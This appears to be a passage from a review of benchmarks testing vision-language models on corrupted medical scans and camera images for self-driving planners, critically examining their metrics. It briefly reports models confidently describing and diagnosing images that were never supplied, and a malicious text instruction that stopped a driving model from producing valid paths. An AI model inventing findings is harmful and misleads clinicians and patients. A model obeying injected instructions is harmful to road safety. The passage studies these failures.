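where $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at strength $s$. A value of 100 means as many errors as CLIP. The model's own clean score does not enter into it. BioMedCLIP has an mCE of 372 on retinal photographs, which looks like a collapse, yet corruption did not change its accuracy at all. RobustMedCLIP has the best mCE on blood cells, 70, and lost 37 points of accuracy there.

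Among the medical models that other groups built, MedCLIP shows the clearest damage, on the MedMNIST-C chest X-rays, which it had to label "normal" or "pneumonia". Corruption lowered its accuracy from 80.1 percent to an average of 53.4 percent. Changing the brightness hardly affected accuracy, while Gaussian noise reduced it to 52.8 percent and pixelation to 37.9 percent.

Imam and colleagues made RobustMedCLIP by adapting BioMedCLIP with what they call few-shot tuning. They trained about 1 percent of its parameters on clean images, using between 1 and 10 percent of each training set. For blood cells, 10 percent is nearly 1,200 images. Going from 1 to 10 percent of the blood cell data raised clean accuracy from 46.4 to 80.1 percent and corrupted accuracy from 31.2 to 42.7 percent. That made the tuned model more accurate on corrupted cells than any other model was on clean ones. But the gap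 between its clean and corrupted scores grew from 15 to 37 points, and going from 7 to 10 percent of the data raised the clean score but lowered the corrupted score by two points. Most of the gain seems to come from learning to tell the cells apart rather than from learning to cope with noise.

### Conversational models on degraded scans

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the tests with conversational models. It gave 40 models 24,894 multiple-choice questions about seven types of image, with 18 kinds of degradation such as patient movement, low-dose noise and the streaks that appear when a CT scanner takes too few views. Three radiologists set two strengths for each kind. The milder one leaves the diagnostic features intact, and the stronger one makes a diagnosis difficult but still possible. A competent reader should therefore lose little accuracy, whereas in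 DriveBench corruption also made people much less accurate.

Average accuracy across all models and both corruption strengths was 36.6 percent, 3.0 points lower than on clean images. GPT-5 was the most accurate at 64.5 percent and lost 3.5 points. GPT-5.1 lost 5.9 points, and the larger MedGemma lost 2.4. Scanner artefacts and movement reduced accuracy the most. They lowered the nine commercial models' accuracy by 5.4 and 4.3 points respectively, compared with 2.2 points for changes in image intensity.

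Liu and colleagues describe a "severe accuracy collapse", which is a strong term for an average drop of three points. They find that most of the loss comes at the stronger setting. If all of it came from there, and both settings had the same number of questions, the average drop at that setting would be about six points. Low starting scores also limit how far some models can fall. For example, the open general-purpose models averaged 10.5 percent on treatment questions.

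Their more worrying finding is that the models stayed confident as accuracy fell. They asked each question ten times and measured how consistently the model chose the same option,

$$C(x)=1-\frac{H(x)}{\log K},$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the ten answers and $K$ the number of options. Average consistency minus accuracy gives what they call the calibration shift, and it widened as the images got worse. This agrees with the driving results of Mammen and colleagues, but consistency is an imperfect stand-in for confidence. On a four-option question, a model that picks one answer seven times in ten and another three times has $C=0.56$. If it is right 70 percent of the time, the measure calls it underconfident. A model that falls back on the same default answer every time counts as fully confident, even if it would admit to doubt when asked.

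*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 40 corruptions, 28 of them specific to a type of scan. On 500 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0 percent, but lost 36.1 points under corruption, while MedGemma lost 3.1. In MedQ-Deg the same Gemini model lost only 2.9 points, about the average, although both benchmarks take questions from the same collection, OmniMedVQA. Harsher corruptions or answers in a format the scoring program could not read might explain part of this difference. *MedFM-Robust* also reports that the largest drop from any single corruption was around 8 points. If that is an average over the five models, it is hard to reconcile with Gemini's 36.1-point loss. The result needs to be replicated before it can justify ranking Gemini below MedGemma.

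In the same study, the effect of corruption depended heavily on the task. MedGemma's accuracy on questions barely fell, but when a version fine-tuned to draw a box around a named structure was given corrupted images, its success rate fell from 65.4 to 22.3 percent. Caption scores hardly changed for any model. Cui and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but they scored captions by word overlap with a reference text, so a caption that changes "no fracture" to "fracture" can still score well.

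In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) tracked models' answers to individual questions as noise or blur increased in 14 steps, ending with a black image. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly and confidently with the clean image. Of their three models, only MedGemma had enough of these to analyse. On yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a collection of questions about radiology images, 37 of MedGemma's 128 answers stayed correct at every noise step, including the black image. The correct answer to 34 of those 37 was "no".

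On retinal photographs, MedGemma chose the option to abstain for all 256 black images when that option came last in the list, but never chose it when Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or the middle. Option order also affected its answers on clean images. MedGemma answered "no" to 65.8 percent of 120 clean VQA-RAD questions in the original order and "yes" to 77.5 percent of them in the reverse order, so at least 43 percent of its answers changed. No degradation in MedQ-Deg changed average scores by nearly as much. A hospital that wants its assistant to abstain on unreadable scans would have to test that behavior with the exact wording it plans to use.

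Before reading a scan, a clinician checks that it shows the right body part, that it is the right way up, and that nothing is obviously wrong with the file. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *MedObvious*, tested 17 models on such checks and found the models unreliable. Several reported anomalies in normal images, and accuracy varied substantially between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the test.

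### Which corruptions resemble real faults

Many of the corruptions in MedFM-Robust imitate faults with known causes, such as streaks from metal implants in CT, ghosting and uneven brightness in MRI, shadows in ultrasound, staining differences in tissue slides, and blinks in OCT. Of the seven corruptions in MediMeta-C, motion blur and changes in brightness or contrast are plausible for X-rays and retinal photographs, and pixelation can occur when someone compresses or resizes a file. Imam and colleagues attribute zoom blur to rapid changes of focus and impulse noise to sensor errors. But a mammography machine seems unlikely to produce zoom blur, and a black image looks more like the result of a failed upload than a bad scan.

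Cui and colleagues set the strength of a corruption by structural similarity, which measures how much the whole image has changed, so a mark that covers only a small nodule counts as very mild. The radiologists' thresholds in MedQ-Deg are a better guide because they depend on whether a person can still make the diagnosis.

### Removing or swapping the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from diagnostic quizzes based on the medical journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. They also picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table shows accuracy in percent with and without images. Random guessing would score 20 percent on the 175 questions.

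| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM, image needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 / 74.9 | 80.0 / 65.0 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 / 68.9 | 66.9 / 37.3 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

GPT-4o's 3.4 percent is arguably the best result in the table, because it mostly refused to answer. The other models scored well above chance on questions that should have been impossible to answer. Gu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned which diagnoses are common and which tend to appear together, and in some cases had learned the published questions.

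GPT-5's visual gain is only 3.7 points on the JAMA questions but 28.6 on the 175 NEJM questions. Losing three points to blur would therefore erase about four-fifths of the gain on JAMA and about a tenth on those NEJM questions. MedQ-Deg's average drop of three points could be a large or small share of the visual gain, which would have to be measured on the same questions. The radiologists who reviewed MedQ-Deg discarded questions they thought could be answered from the text alone, but that check and another for corruptions that destroyed the evidence together removed only 8.3 percent of the pairs.

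People probably fail to spot many such questions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, without providing the images or mentioning that they were missing. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average, and more on the medical benchmarks than on the general ones. They also described the missing images in detail. When asked to diagnose nonexistent images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal results.

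Lucky guesses inflate the 70 to 80 percent figure. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70 percent with the image would keep 71 percent of its accuracy without it by tossing a coin. Asadi and colleagues also state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than what the images added. Their own figures for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, which is part of one of MedQ-Deg's three source collections, narrowly contradict this. The model answered 37.9 percent of questions correctly without images and 77.8 percent with them, so the images added 39.9 points. GPT-5.1 fits the claim much better, with 43.9 percent correct without images and 65.5 percent with them.

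Their remedy is to delete every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74 percent of MedXpertQA-MM. Some of that is luck again, since at least one of three models guessing independently at random among five options would be right on $1-0.8^3$, or 49 percent, of the questions. The remaining questions are also the ones on which the text misleads the models. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on what was left of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, which is below chance and probably understates how well it interprets images. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned sets only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. The cleaning changed the ranking of those models on two of three benchmarks.

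Asadi and colleagues gave a more direct demonstration with chest X-rays. They took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, the largest public set of chest X-ray questions. On the hidden test set, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The benchmark's wording evidently contains enough patterns to produce a winning score without the images, so blurring them would not lower this model's score.

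How researchers run a text-only control also affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. A control that announces the missing image can therefore understate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

Models can still use the images. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that removing the images lowered the accuracy of two small Qwen3-VL models by 16 and 17 points, to 33 and 37 percent, where chance is 25 percent. Benchmark design can also make questions harder to answer without the image. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain MRI scans, balances its yes and no answers and drops question templates that nearly always have the same answer. Text-only accuracy on it is 5 points above chance, compared with 24 points on a set drawn from medical textbooks.

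Swapping images tests something that a blank image cannot, because the model still receives a plausible scan. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. They read this as reliance on memorised pairings of images and answers, though some of the new images may have been harder, and a model that ignored its images would rarely have given the new answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shuffled images among questions instead. One model scored 50 percent on the PMC-VQA benchmark with the right images and 25 percent with shuffled ones. After further training on image questions, it scored 57 and 44 percent. Because it now depended less on the image, its loss of accuracy on corrupted images might well have shrunk too, which would have counted as an improvement in robustness. With only 100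 questions per benchmark, the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

### From multiple choice to patients

A multiple-choice question gives the model a list of candidate diagnoses. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), which uses Polish medical examination questions, models beat chance when they saw only the answer options, without the question or image. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy also depends heavily on the wrong options. On the 175 questions that need an image, they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.9 percent with the image, and fell from 37.7 to 20.0 percent, the level of chance, without it. A blurred scan may therefore reduce a model's accuracy more when it drafts a report without a list of options than when it chooses among five.

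Most test questions also show only one image or a few, whereas a radiologist would usually have the whole examination, the patient's history and earlier scans. Gu and colleagues had clinicians rate benchmarks on such demands, including how much reasoning and careful looking each one requires. The clinicians rated OmniMedVQA, which supplies questions to both MedQ-Deg and MedFM-Robust, low on reasoning and visual difficulty. In a clinic, an earlier scan may show clearly what the current, blurred one does not, but a detailed history may also let a model produce a convincing answer without using the scan, as the JAMA results suggest.

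Test sets contain far more disease than most clinics see. About 79 percent of MediMeta-C's retinal photographs appear to be abnormal, for example, whereas most people who attend screening are healthy. This matters because accuracy mixes two things: sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the system identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. With $\pi$ for the share of patients who are ill,

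$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{specificity}.$$

In a hypothetical clinic, 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. Poor scans reduce the system's sensitivity from 90 to 60 percent, but its specificity rises from 90 to 91.6 percent because it answers "healthy" more often.

| | Clean scans | Poor scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 45 | 30 |
| Ill patients missed | 5 | 20 |
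| Healthy patients cleared | 855 | 870 |
| False alarms | 95 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy is unchanged, but four times as many ill patients go home undiagnosed. In a test set where half the patients are ill, the same change would lower accuracy from 90 to 75.8 percent. Including more ill patients in the test set makes this failure easier to notice, but it understates the opposite one. If poor scans left sensitivity unchanged and lowered specificity from 90 to 80 percent, accuracy would fall by 5 points in the half-ill test set and by 9.5 points in the clinic, which would have 95 more false alarms for every 1,000 patients.

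A model can realistically fail by shifting towards "no". Hao and Floresca found that at the noise level where MedGemma's confident accuracy on VQA-RAD fell to that of always giving the same answer, every wrong answer was a "yes" that had become a "no". The pattern disappeared when they reversed the order of the options, so the format of the question may determine whether such a model misses disease or raises false alarms on a bad scan.

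## Planned trajectories from corrupted camera images

Scoring planned paths removes one of the four inferences between a benchmark score and a harm, because a car's controller receives the path as its input. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both of NVIDIA, ran an open-loop test of this kind on Alpamayo R1, the NVIDIA model that explains its driving decision in a sentence and plans 64 waypoints over 6.4 seconds. They had the model plan a path for 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first with clean images and then with eight corrupted versions: random noise at four strengths, a darkened image, a brightened image, and simulated light and dense fog, with visibility of about 500 and 100 metres respectively. They applied the same corruption to every camera but left the record of the car's recent motion intact.

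| Condition | ADE (m) | Explanations changed | Paths beyond the paper's 5 m threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 | – | – |
| Noise, strength 10 | 2.01 | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightened | 2.06 | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Darkened | 2.06 | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, strength 30 | 2.07 | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, strength 50 | 2.16 | 45.4% | 61.0% |
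| Noise, strength 70 | 2.30 | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The average path got only slightly worse, with even the strongest noise raising ADE by just 0.30 metres. A path that continues straight ahead at the current speed has an ADE of 6.32 metres. If the model could do no better than that without images, the strongest noise removed about 7 percent of the improvement the images provide. But the model also receives data on the car's recent turning and acceleration, so it might do better than the straight path without images, and the share lost to noise would then be larger. A run with blank images would give a better baseline.

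The explanations changed much more often. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count an explanation as changed if even one word differs. In their example, the explanation first described keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, but with corrupted images it stated that nothing needed attention. Across all eight corruptions, 5,443 of 15,968 explanations changed. The paper's central result is that the path deviated from the clean one by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

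### How far 21.8 metres is

The 21.8 metres is probably not a literal distance on the road, where it would span about six lanes. The calculation below is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's published averages.

Pooling both groups gives a mean deviation of about 10.2 metres. However, the clean and corrupted paths cannot be that far apart on average. At any moment, the gap between them is at most the distance from the clean path to the human driver's path plus the distance from there to the corrupted path. Averaging over all waypoints and scenes gives

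$$\text{mean gap}\;\le\;\mathrm{ADE}_{\text{clean}}+\mathrm{ADE}_{\text{corrupted}},$$

which is 4.3 metres even under the strongest noise. The 10.2 metres must therefore be something other than a mean gap. The paper's formula is a norm of the difference between two whole paths. With $d_t$ for the gap at waypoint $t$, such a norm is

$$L=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}d_t^2}=8\,d_{\text{rms}},$$

or eight times the root-mean-square gap per waypoint. On this reading, 21.8 metres is a typical gap of 2.7 metres, 4.1 metres is a gap of 0.5 metres, and the paper's threshold of 5 metres is a gap of about 0.6 metres. A later paper on the same data, Priyadershi and Frtunikj's *When and How Severely* (2026), calls the quantity an "aggregated" displacement over the 64 steps, which fits.

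Dividing both numbers by eight keeps the 5.3-fold difference between the groups but changes what the threshold means. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a deviation of more than 5 metres as "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds". If the gap between the two paths grows steadily from zero, a norm of 5 metres means a gap of only 1.1 metres after 6.4 seconds, and a norm of 21.8 metres means a gap of 4.7 metres. The gap can lie along the lane rather than across it, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 1.1 metres in less than a tenth of a second.

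The deviation also measures distance from the model's own clean-image path, which may itself be wrong. Under the strongest noise, the typical gap inferred from the published figures was about 2 metres per waypoint, yet ADE rose by only 0.30 metres. Many paths planned from corrupted images seem to have differed from the clean-image path without being much further from the human driver's.

### A changed explanation as an alarm

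Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using a changed explanation as an alarm for unsafe paths, which they define as those that deviate from the clean path by more than 5 metres. Over all conditions, the alarm went off for 64.7 percent of the unsafe paths (its recall) and 10.2 percent of the others. About 7,000 of the 15,968 paths were unsafe by this definition. The alarm detected roughly 4,500 of them, missed 2,500 and went off for about 900 paths that were not unsafe.

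The alarm works best when the images are only slightly damaged. Under the weakest noise, it caught 78.7 percent of the unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 4.1 percent of the rest. Under the strongest noise, it caught 63.3 percent and raised false alarms on 27.1 percent. It caught the smallest share in dense fog, 60.0 percent. The paper suggests that the alarm gets worse because, once the image is bad enough, the language part of the model produces familiar phrases while the path goes wrong independently.

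Even the lowest of these false alarm rates, 4.1 percent, would be troublesome in a car. A system that checked once a second would raise two or three false alarms a minute on average, probably in bursts because the checks would not be independent.

The more basic obstacle is that the alarm compares an explanation from a clean image with one from a corrupted image of the same moment. A car in fog has only the foggy image, and if it had a clean one, it could plan from that. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and do not claim to have a monitor that a car could use. They suggest comparing explanations from consecutive frames, or training a small classifier to use the explanation alone to predict large deviations, but they tested neither. Comparing frames would work poorly in steady fog, because an explanation that stays wrong in the same way would not trigger the alarm. It could cause false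 alarms when explanations change for good reasons, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The model was also slow, taking 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a single data-centre GPU, longer than the 6.4 seconds that the path covers.

A monitor can work without the clean image by checking whether the path does what the explanation describes. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, built one for the newer Alpamayo 1.5 and labelled 150 pairs of explanations and paths by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because the images did not support what they described. Among the 100 reliable ones, 26 came with a path that did not match. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The monitor flagged most of the unsafe mismatches but also gave many false alarms. It cannot detect one kind of error that matters in fog, because if the model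 overlooks a car, writes that the lane is clear and plans its path accordingly, the explanation and the path agree.

### Would another random seed have changed the explanation?

Alpamayo R1 picks each word partly at random, so two runs on the same clean image can produce different explanations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run and argue that sampling therefore plays no part in the changes they count. A fixed seed makes each run repeatable, but a barely visible change in the image can still shift the word probabilities enough to change one word, and the rest of the sentence follows from that word. To separate this effect from a real failure to perceive the scene, they would have had to run the clean images again with another seed and count how many explanations changed, but they report no such run.

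Some of their results suggest that the count would not be small. The weakest noise raised ADE by 0.01 metres, which is indistinguishable from zero, yet it changed 18.1 percent of the explanations and pushed 18.8 percent of the paths past the threshold. The link between explanation and path was also much stronger under the weakest noise, where paths with a changed explanation deviated 12.8 times as much as the others, compared with 2.7 times under the strongest noise. Random variation could produce this pattern if one different word altered both the explanation and the path that follows it.

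Priyadershi and Frtunikj smoothed or compressed the corrupted images with six standard methods before giving them to the model, and none helped significantly. Filtering reduced the planned trajectory's deviation by 9.8 metres where it had been above 30 metres, and increased it by 7.9 metres where it had been below 10. They think smoothing harms images that are only mildly degraded. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, since cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again, even if the filter does nothing.

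Chance cannot explain all the changes, because the strongest noise changed almost three times as many explanations as the weakest. If resampling alone changed 18 percent of explanations, it would account for about a third of the changes under the strongest noise and nearly all of those under the weakest. Outside driving, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that language models' reasoning results vary between runs even with sampling randomness turned off. Such a baseline is not difficult to measure. *Hidden Hazards* (2026), a study of collisions, ran its clean scenes twice and found a difference of only 0.1 percentage points.

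It is also unclear how many of the changed explanations describe a different decision. *Lost in Fog* reports that 98.9 percent of them change an action word or the object mentioned, and that almost none are pure paraphrases. The later paper reports that 71 percent keep the same category of action. Both can be true if the model often gives a new reason for the same manoeuvre. The amount of rewording does not help identify which explanations describe a different decision, because among changed explanations it barely correlates with how far the path moved ($r=-0.027$).

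### Eleven planners on the same damaged images

*Lost in Fog* covers one model. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, compared many. The team, from Wuhan University and the carmaker Great Wall Motor, ran planners from different developers on 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, with the same corruptions and the same scoring software. NAVSIM's PDM score for a four-second path is

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=100\cdot \mathrm{NC}\cdot \mathrm{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12},$$

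where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a margin before a possible collision, and C for comfort. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a path that leaves the road scores zero however smooth it is.

Small differences between paths can therefore matter a lot. In one scene, a planner produced six paths that differed by at most about half a metre. Two scored 87, and the other four scored zero because they left the drivable area. ADE would hardly distinguish these paths. The threshold in *Lost in Fog* seems to represent a gap of 0.6 metres per waypoint, which could also matter, since half a metre is harmless on an empty lane but not beside a kerb.

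The table shows PDMS for seven of the models. DriveBase+ is Fu and colleagues' own model, which they trained on blurred and darkened images.

| Model | Clean | Blur | Half brightness | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.7 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
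| OneVL | 88.9 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| NoRD | 85.8 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| DriveBase+ | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 86.0 |

The released versions of ReCogDrive-2B, WAM-Flow and AutoVLA lost between 1.9 and 7.2 points on average under blur and darkening, and between 1.6 and 4.5 points under motion blur, heavy compression and noise. Other models lost less, and OneVL lost only 0.7 points under motion blur, compression and noise. The models differed much more in bad weather. AutoVLA lost 30 points in simulated fog and 33 in snow, while Qwen-Drive lost less than two points in either.

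A model's score on clean images only weakly predicts its rank in snow. Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models by their scores on clean images and on each type of corruption. For snow, the rank correlation with clean images was 0.38 and 17 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, while only four pairs did with added noise. Some reversals mean little because several models are nearly tied on clean images, so a small change can swap them. But near-ties don't explain why AutoVLA fell from sixth place to last in fog and snow, or why OneVL rose from seventh to second in snow. If simulated snow ranks the models as real snow would, someone choosing a planner for a snowy city by its published clean score could easily pick the wrong one.

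Fu and colleagues also replaced every camera image with plain grey to show how much each planner relies on its cameras, much as a text-only control shows how much a model relies on an image to answer a question. AutoVLA and DriveBase, a smaller forerunner of DriveBase+, lost between 43 and 50 points, so both clearly use their cameras. Measured against its loss on grey images, AutoVLA lost roughly 60 to 75 percent of its cameras' contribution in fog and snow. An early version of NoRD lost only 19 points on grey images, so its small losses under blur and noise partly reflect how little it relied on its cameras.

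Some published NAVSIM scores are better than any car could achieve, because the developers let the model plan several paths and report the one that scores best against the recorded outcome, which a car cannot know in advance. Fu and colleagues found that picking the best of six paths adds 0.9 to 1.3 points for three of the planners, more than the 0.83-point spread among the five best earlier methods. They score only one path per scene in their own comparisons.

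### Training on the corruptions in the test

Training on corrupted images can remove most of the loss in a planner's score if the developers know which corruption to expect. Fu and colleagues trained one planner on clean images only and another on equal parts clean, blurred and darkened images. The mixed training cut the average drop under blur and darkening from 2.20 to 0.38 points and left the clean score unchanged. In the one training run they analysed in detail, the improvement under the three corruptions absent from training was 0.61 points. Nearly all of it came from motion blur, which resembles the blur in the training set, while scores under noise and compression hardly improved. Training on darkened images alone did little to reduce the drop under blur.

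The same recipe worked on planners with quite different designs, so it is probably useful in practice. But it makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a small drop under blur may only mean that the developers trained on blur. DriveBase+, for example, loses 0.3 points on average under the two corruptions it was trained on, but more than five in snow, which its training did not include. A buyer would need to know which corruptions the training included and test the car on others.

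Later training can undo part of the gain. Many planners go through a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which they try several paths for a scene and learn to favour those that score higher. When Fu and colleagues applied a standard version of this to the planner trained on corrupted images, its score on clean images rose by about four points, but its drop under blur and darkening more than doubled, from 0.38 to 0.84 points. With blurred images, the planner made more progress along the road but kept less margin before a possible collision and caused more collisions. The effect is small in points but goes in the wrong direction for safety, since a cautious driver slows down when they can't see well.

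The choice of score also affects which planner looks best. A newer version of NAVSIM adds, among other things, a measure of consistency between consecutive plans. On that version's overall score, DriveBase+ gets 81.2 with clean images, behind OneVL with 88.9 and AutoVLA with 88.8. Fu and colleagues do not report this score for corrupted images.

### Ratios that flatter a poor driver

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, report collisions, which are easier to interpret than points. They corrupted 5,689 frames from nuScenes in six ways, each at three strengths, and checked whether the planned path would hit something in the recorded scene. To measure robustness they divide the collision rate with corrupted images by the rate with clean ones:

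$$\mathrm{MCC}=100\cdot\frac{\text{collision rate, corrupted}}{\text{collision rate, clean}}\cdot\left(1+\frac{\text{invalid outputs}}{\text{samples}}\right).$$

A value of 100 means no change. The last factor penalises models that fail to produce a usable path. The table gives collision rates in percent, with MCC in brackets. UniAD and VAD are planners without a language model.

| Model | Clean | Dark | Bright | Fog | Snow | Motion |
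|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13 | 0.35 (269) | 0.52 (400) | 0.56 (431) | 0.69 (531) | 1.18 (908) |
| VAD | 0.22 | 0.45 (205) | 0.32 (145) | 0.30 (136) | 0.89 (405) | 0.62 (282) |
| DriveVLM | 0.29 | 0.50 (173) | 0.45 (155) | 0.44 (153) | 0.49 (170) | 0.38 (133) |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58 | 0.55 (96) | 0.53 (91) | 0.57 (100) | 0.58 (100) | 0.54 (93) |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.14 | 0.25 (172) | 0.16 (109) | 0.17 (122) | 0.17 (120) | 0.16 (109) |

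Under excessive brightness, UniAD and OpenEMMA collide almost equally often, in 0.52 and 0.53 percent of cases. OpenEMMA still looks more than four times as robust by score, at 91 against UniAD's 400, because it already collides in 0.58 percent of cases with clean images, 4.5 times as often as UniAD. Liao and colleagues point out this effect of OpenEMMA's high starting rate, but still conclude from such ratios that planners built on language models are safer when sensors degrade. The collision rates support this only in part. UniAD collides less often than OpenEMMA in the dark, about as often in brightness and fog, more often in snow, and much more often under the motion corruption.

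The ratios are also based on very few collisions. A rate of 0.13 percent is about seven of 5,689 frames. With three more collisions on clean images, UniAD's score for brightness would have been about 285 instead of 400.

MCC penalizes unusable outputs too lightly to reflect how often a model fails. Liao and colleagues also tampered with the text instructions, and one malicious sentence made RoboDriveVLM return no valid path for 2,916 of the 5,689 frames. Its collision rate on the remaining frames was low, so its MCC was 101, almost the same as for undisturbed driving, even though it had failed on about half the frames.

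RoboDriveVLM, the team's own model, has the lowest collision rate in the table under every corruption, but not on clean images. Its advantage under corruption comes partly from also using laser and radar data. With cameras alone, its collision rate in fog rose from 0.17 to 0.29 percent. The averages over three corruption strengths hide a jump in the full model's collision rate under darkness. The rate stayed at 0.14 percent in mild and moderate darkness but rose to 0.46 percent in severe darkness, even though darkness does not affect a laser sensor. Liao and colleagues rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA on a different base model and only partly trained them, so the table's results for these two are weak evidence about the originals.

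Percentage limits on ADE have the same weakness. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj count noise as tolerable if ADE stays within 15 percent of its clean value. By this rule, Alpamayo R1 tolerates the strongest noise at stop signals but not when following a vehicle. Yet ADE grew slightly more at stop signals, by up to 0.36 metres compared with 0.34 for following. The stop-signal results meet the limit because their clean ADE is 2.47 metres, which allows a larger increase than the 1.75 metres for following. They are also fragile, meeting the limit at the strongest noise in only 56 percent of random resamples of the data. A lenient limit is a poor choice for stop signals because, when the explanation changed there, 11.8 percent of the paths fell into the two groups with the largest deviations, about four times the share for keeping a lane.

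### Alpamayo's paths and Alpamayo's answers

Alpamayo is one of the few model families with results for both planned paths and driving questions under corruption. In dense fog, ADE for Alpamayo R1 rose by 0.09 metres, or 4.5 percent. Mammen and colleagues found that fog lowered Alpamayo 1.5's score by 2.6 points on one set of driving questions, which could be chance, and did not lower it on another. Both results suggest that simulated fog does little harm on average, but they may not justify using the questions as an easier substitute for the path test.

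The agreement is much weaker than it looks because the two studies tested different versions of the model on different recordings. Fog is the only corruption that appears in both, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj used a physical model of how fog scatters light, while Mammen and colleagues laid a patchy white layer of random opacity over the image. One study also brightened the whole image, while the other added a patch of glare. The path test did not include motion blur or a blocked lens, and the question test did not include darkness or added noise, which did the most damage to the paths.

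When the image is poor, the model can still plan a decent path on a quiet road from the car's speed and whether it is turning, but that information doesn't help it count the pedestrians waiting at a crossing. ADE can therefore stay low in a scene where the model would miscount the pedestrians, and the miscount may not matter until one of them steps into the road. To find out whether wrong answers predict bad paths, researchers would have to test one version of the model on both tasks with the same corrupted images and compare the results scene by scene, because an average for each task doesn't show whether the errors occur in the same scenes.

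The studies do agree that the model fails to signal when it cannot see. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that Alpamayo R1 wrote phrases like "since the lane ahead is clear" just as confidently with corrupted images as with clean ones. Alpamayo 1.5's confidence was also uninformative in the question test, so a fallback triggered by either version's expressions of doubt would often activate too late.

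## Collisions when a road user is hidden or the car drives in simulation

The trajectory tests corrupt the whole camera image, but dirt on a lens or a low sun usually spoils only part of it, and the damage matters much less over the sky than over a pedestrian on the road. *Hidden Hazards* (November 2026), by Zikun Guo and Chongchong Song, who works at a research institute of the carmaker Geely, introduces a benchmark called HIDE to measure the difference. It puts the same glare or dirt either over a road user in the car's path or elsewhere in the image, and counts how often the planned path ends in a collision.

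### The same dirt in two places

Guo and Song started from 5,043 moments in nuScenes. They kept those with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist at most 35 metres ahead and close to the route the human driver then took. They used the driver's route because, on a bend, the object straight ahead may be a parked car that the driver never approaches. That left 691 scenes from 80 drives in Singapore and Boston. The nearest road user was a car in 429 scenes and a pedestrian in 170, and was typically about 19 metres away.

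Each scene has two versions, one with a bright flare or a dark, blurred disc over the road user, and one with it at the far side of the same camera's image, at the same height and strength. Guo and Song attribute the difference in collisions to losing sight of the road user. That is mostly reasonable, but the disc covers more than a quarter of the image, so it also hides the surrounding road. To separate the two effects, they would need to test whether the planner also speeds up when the disc covers an empty road.

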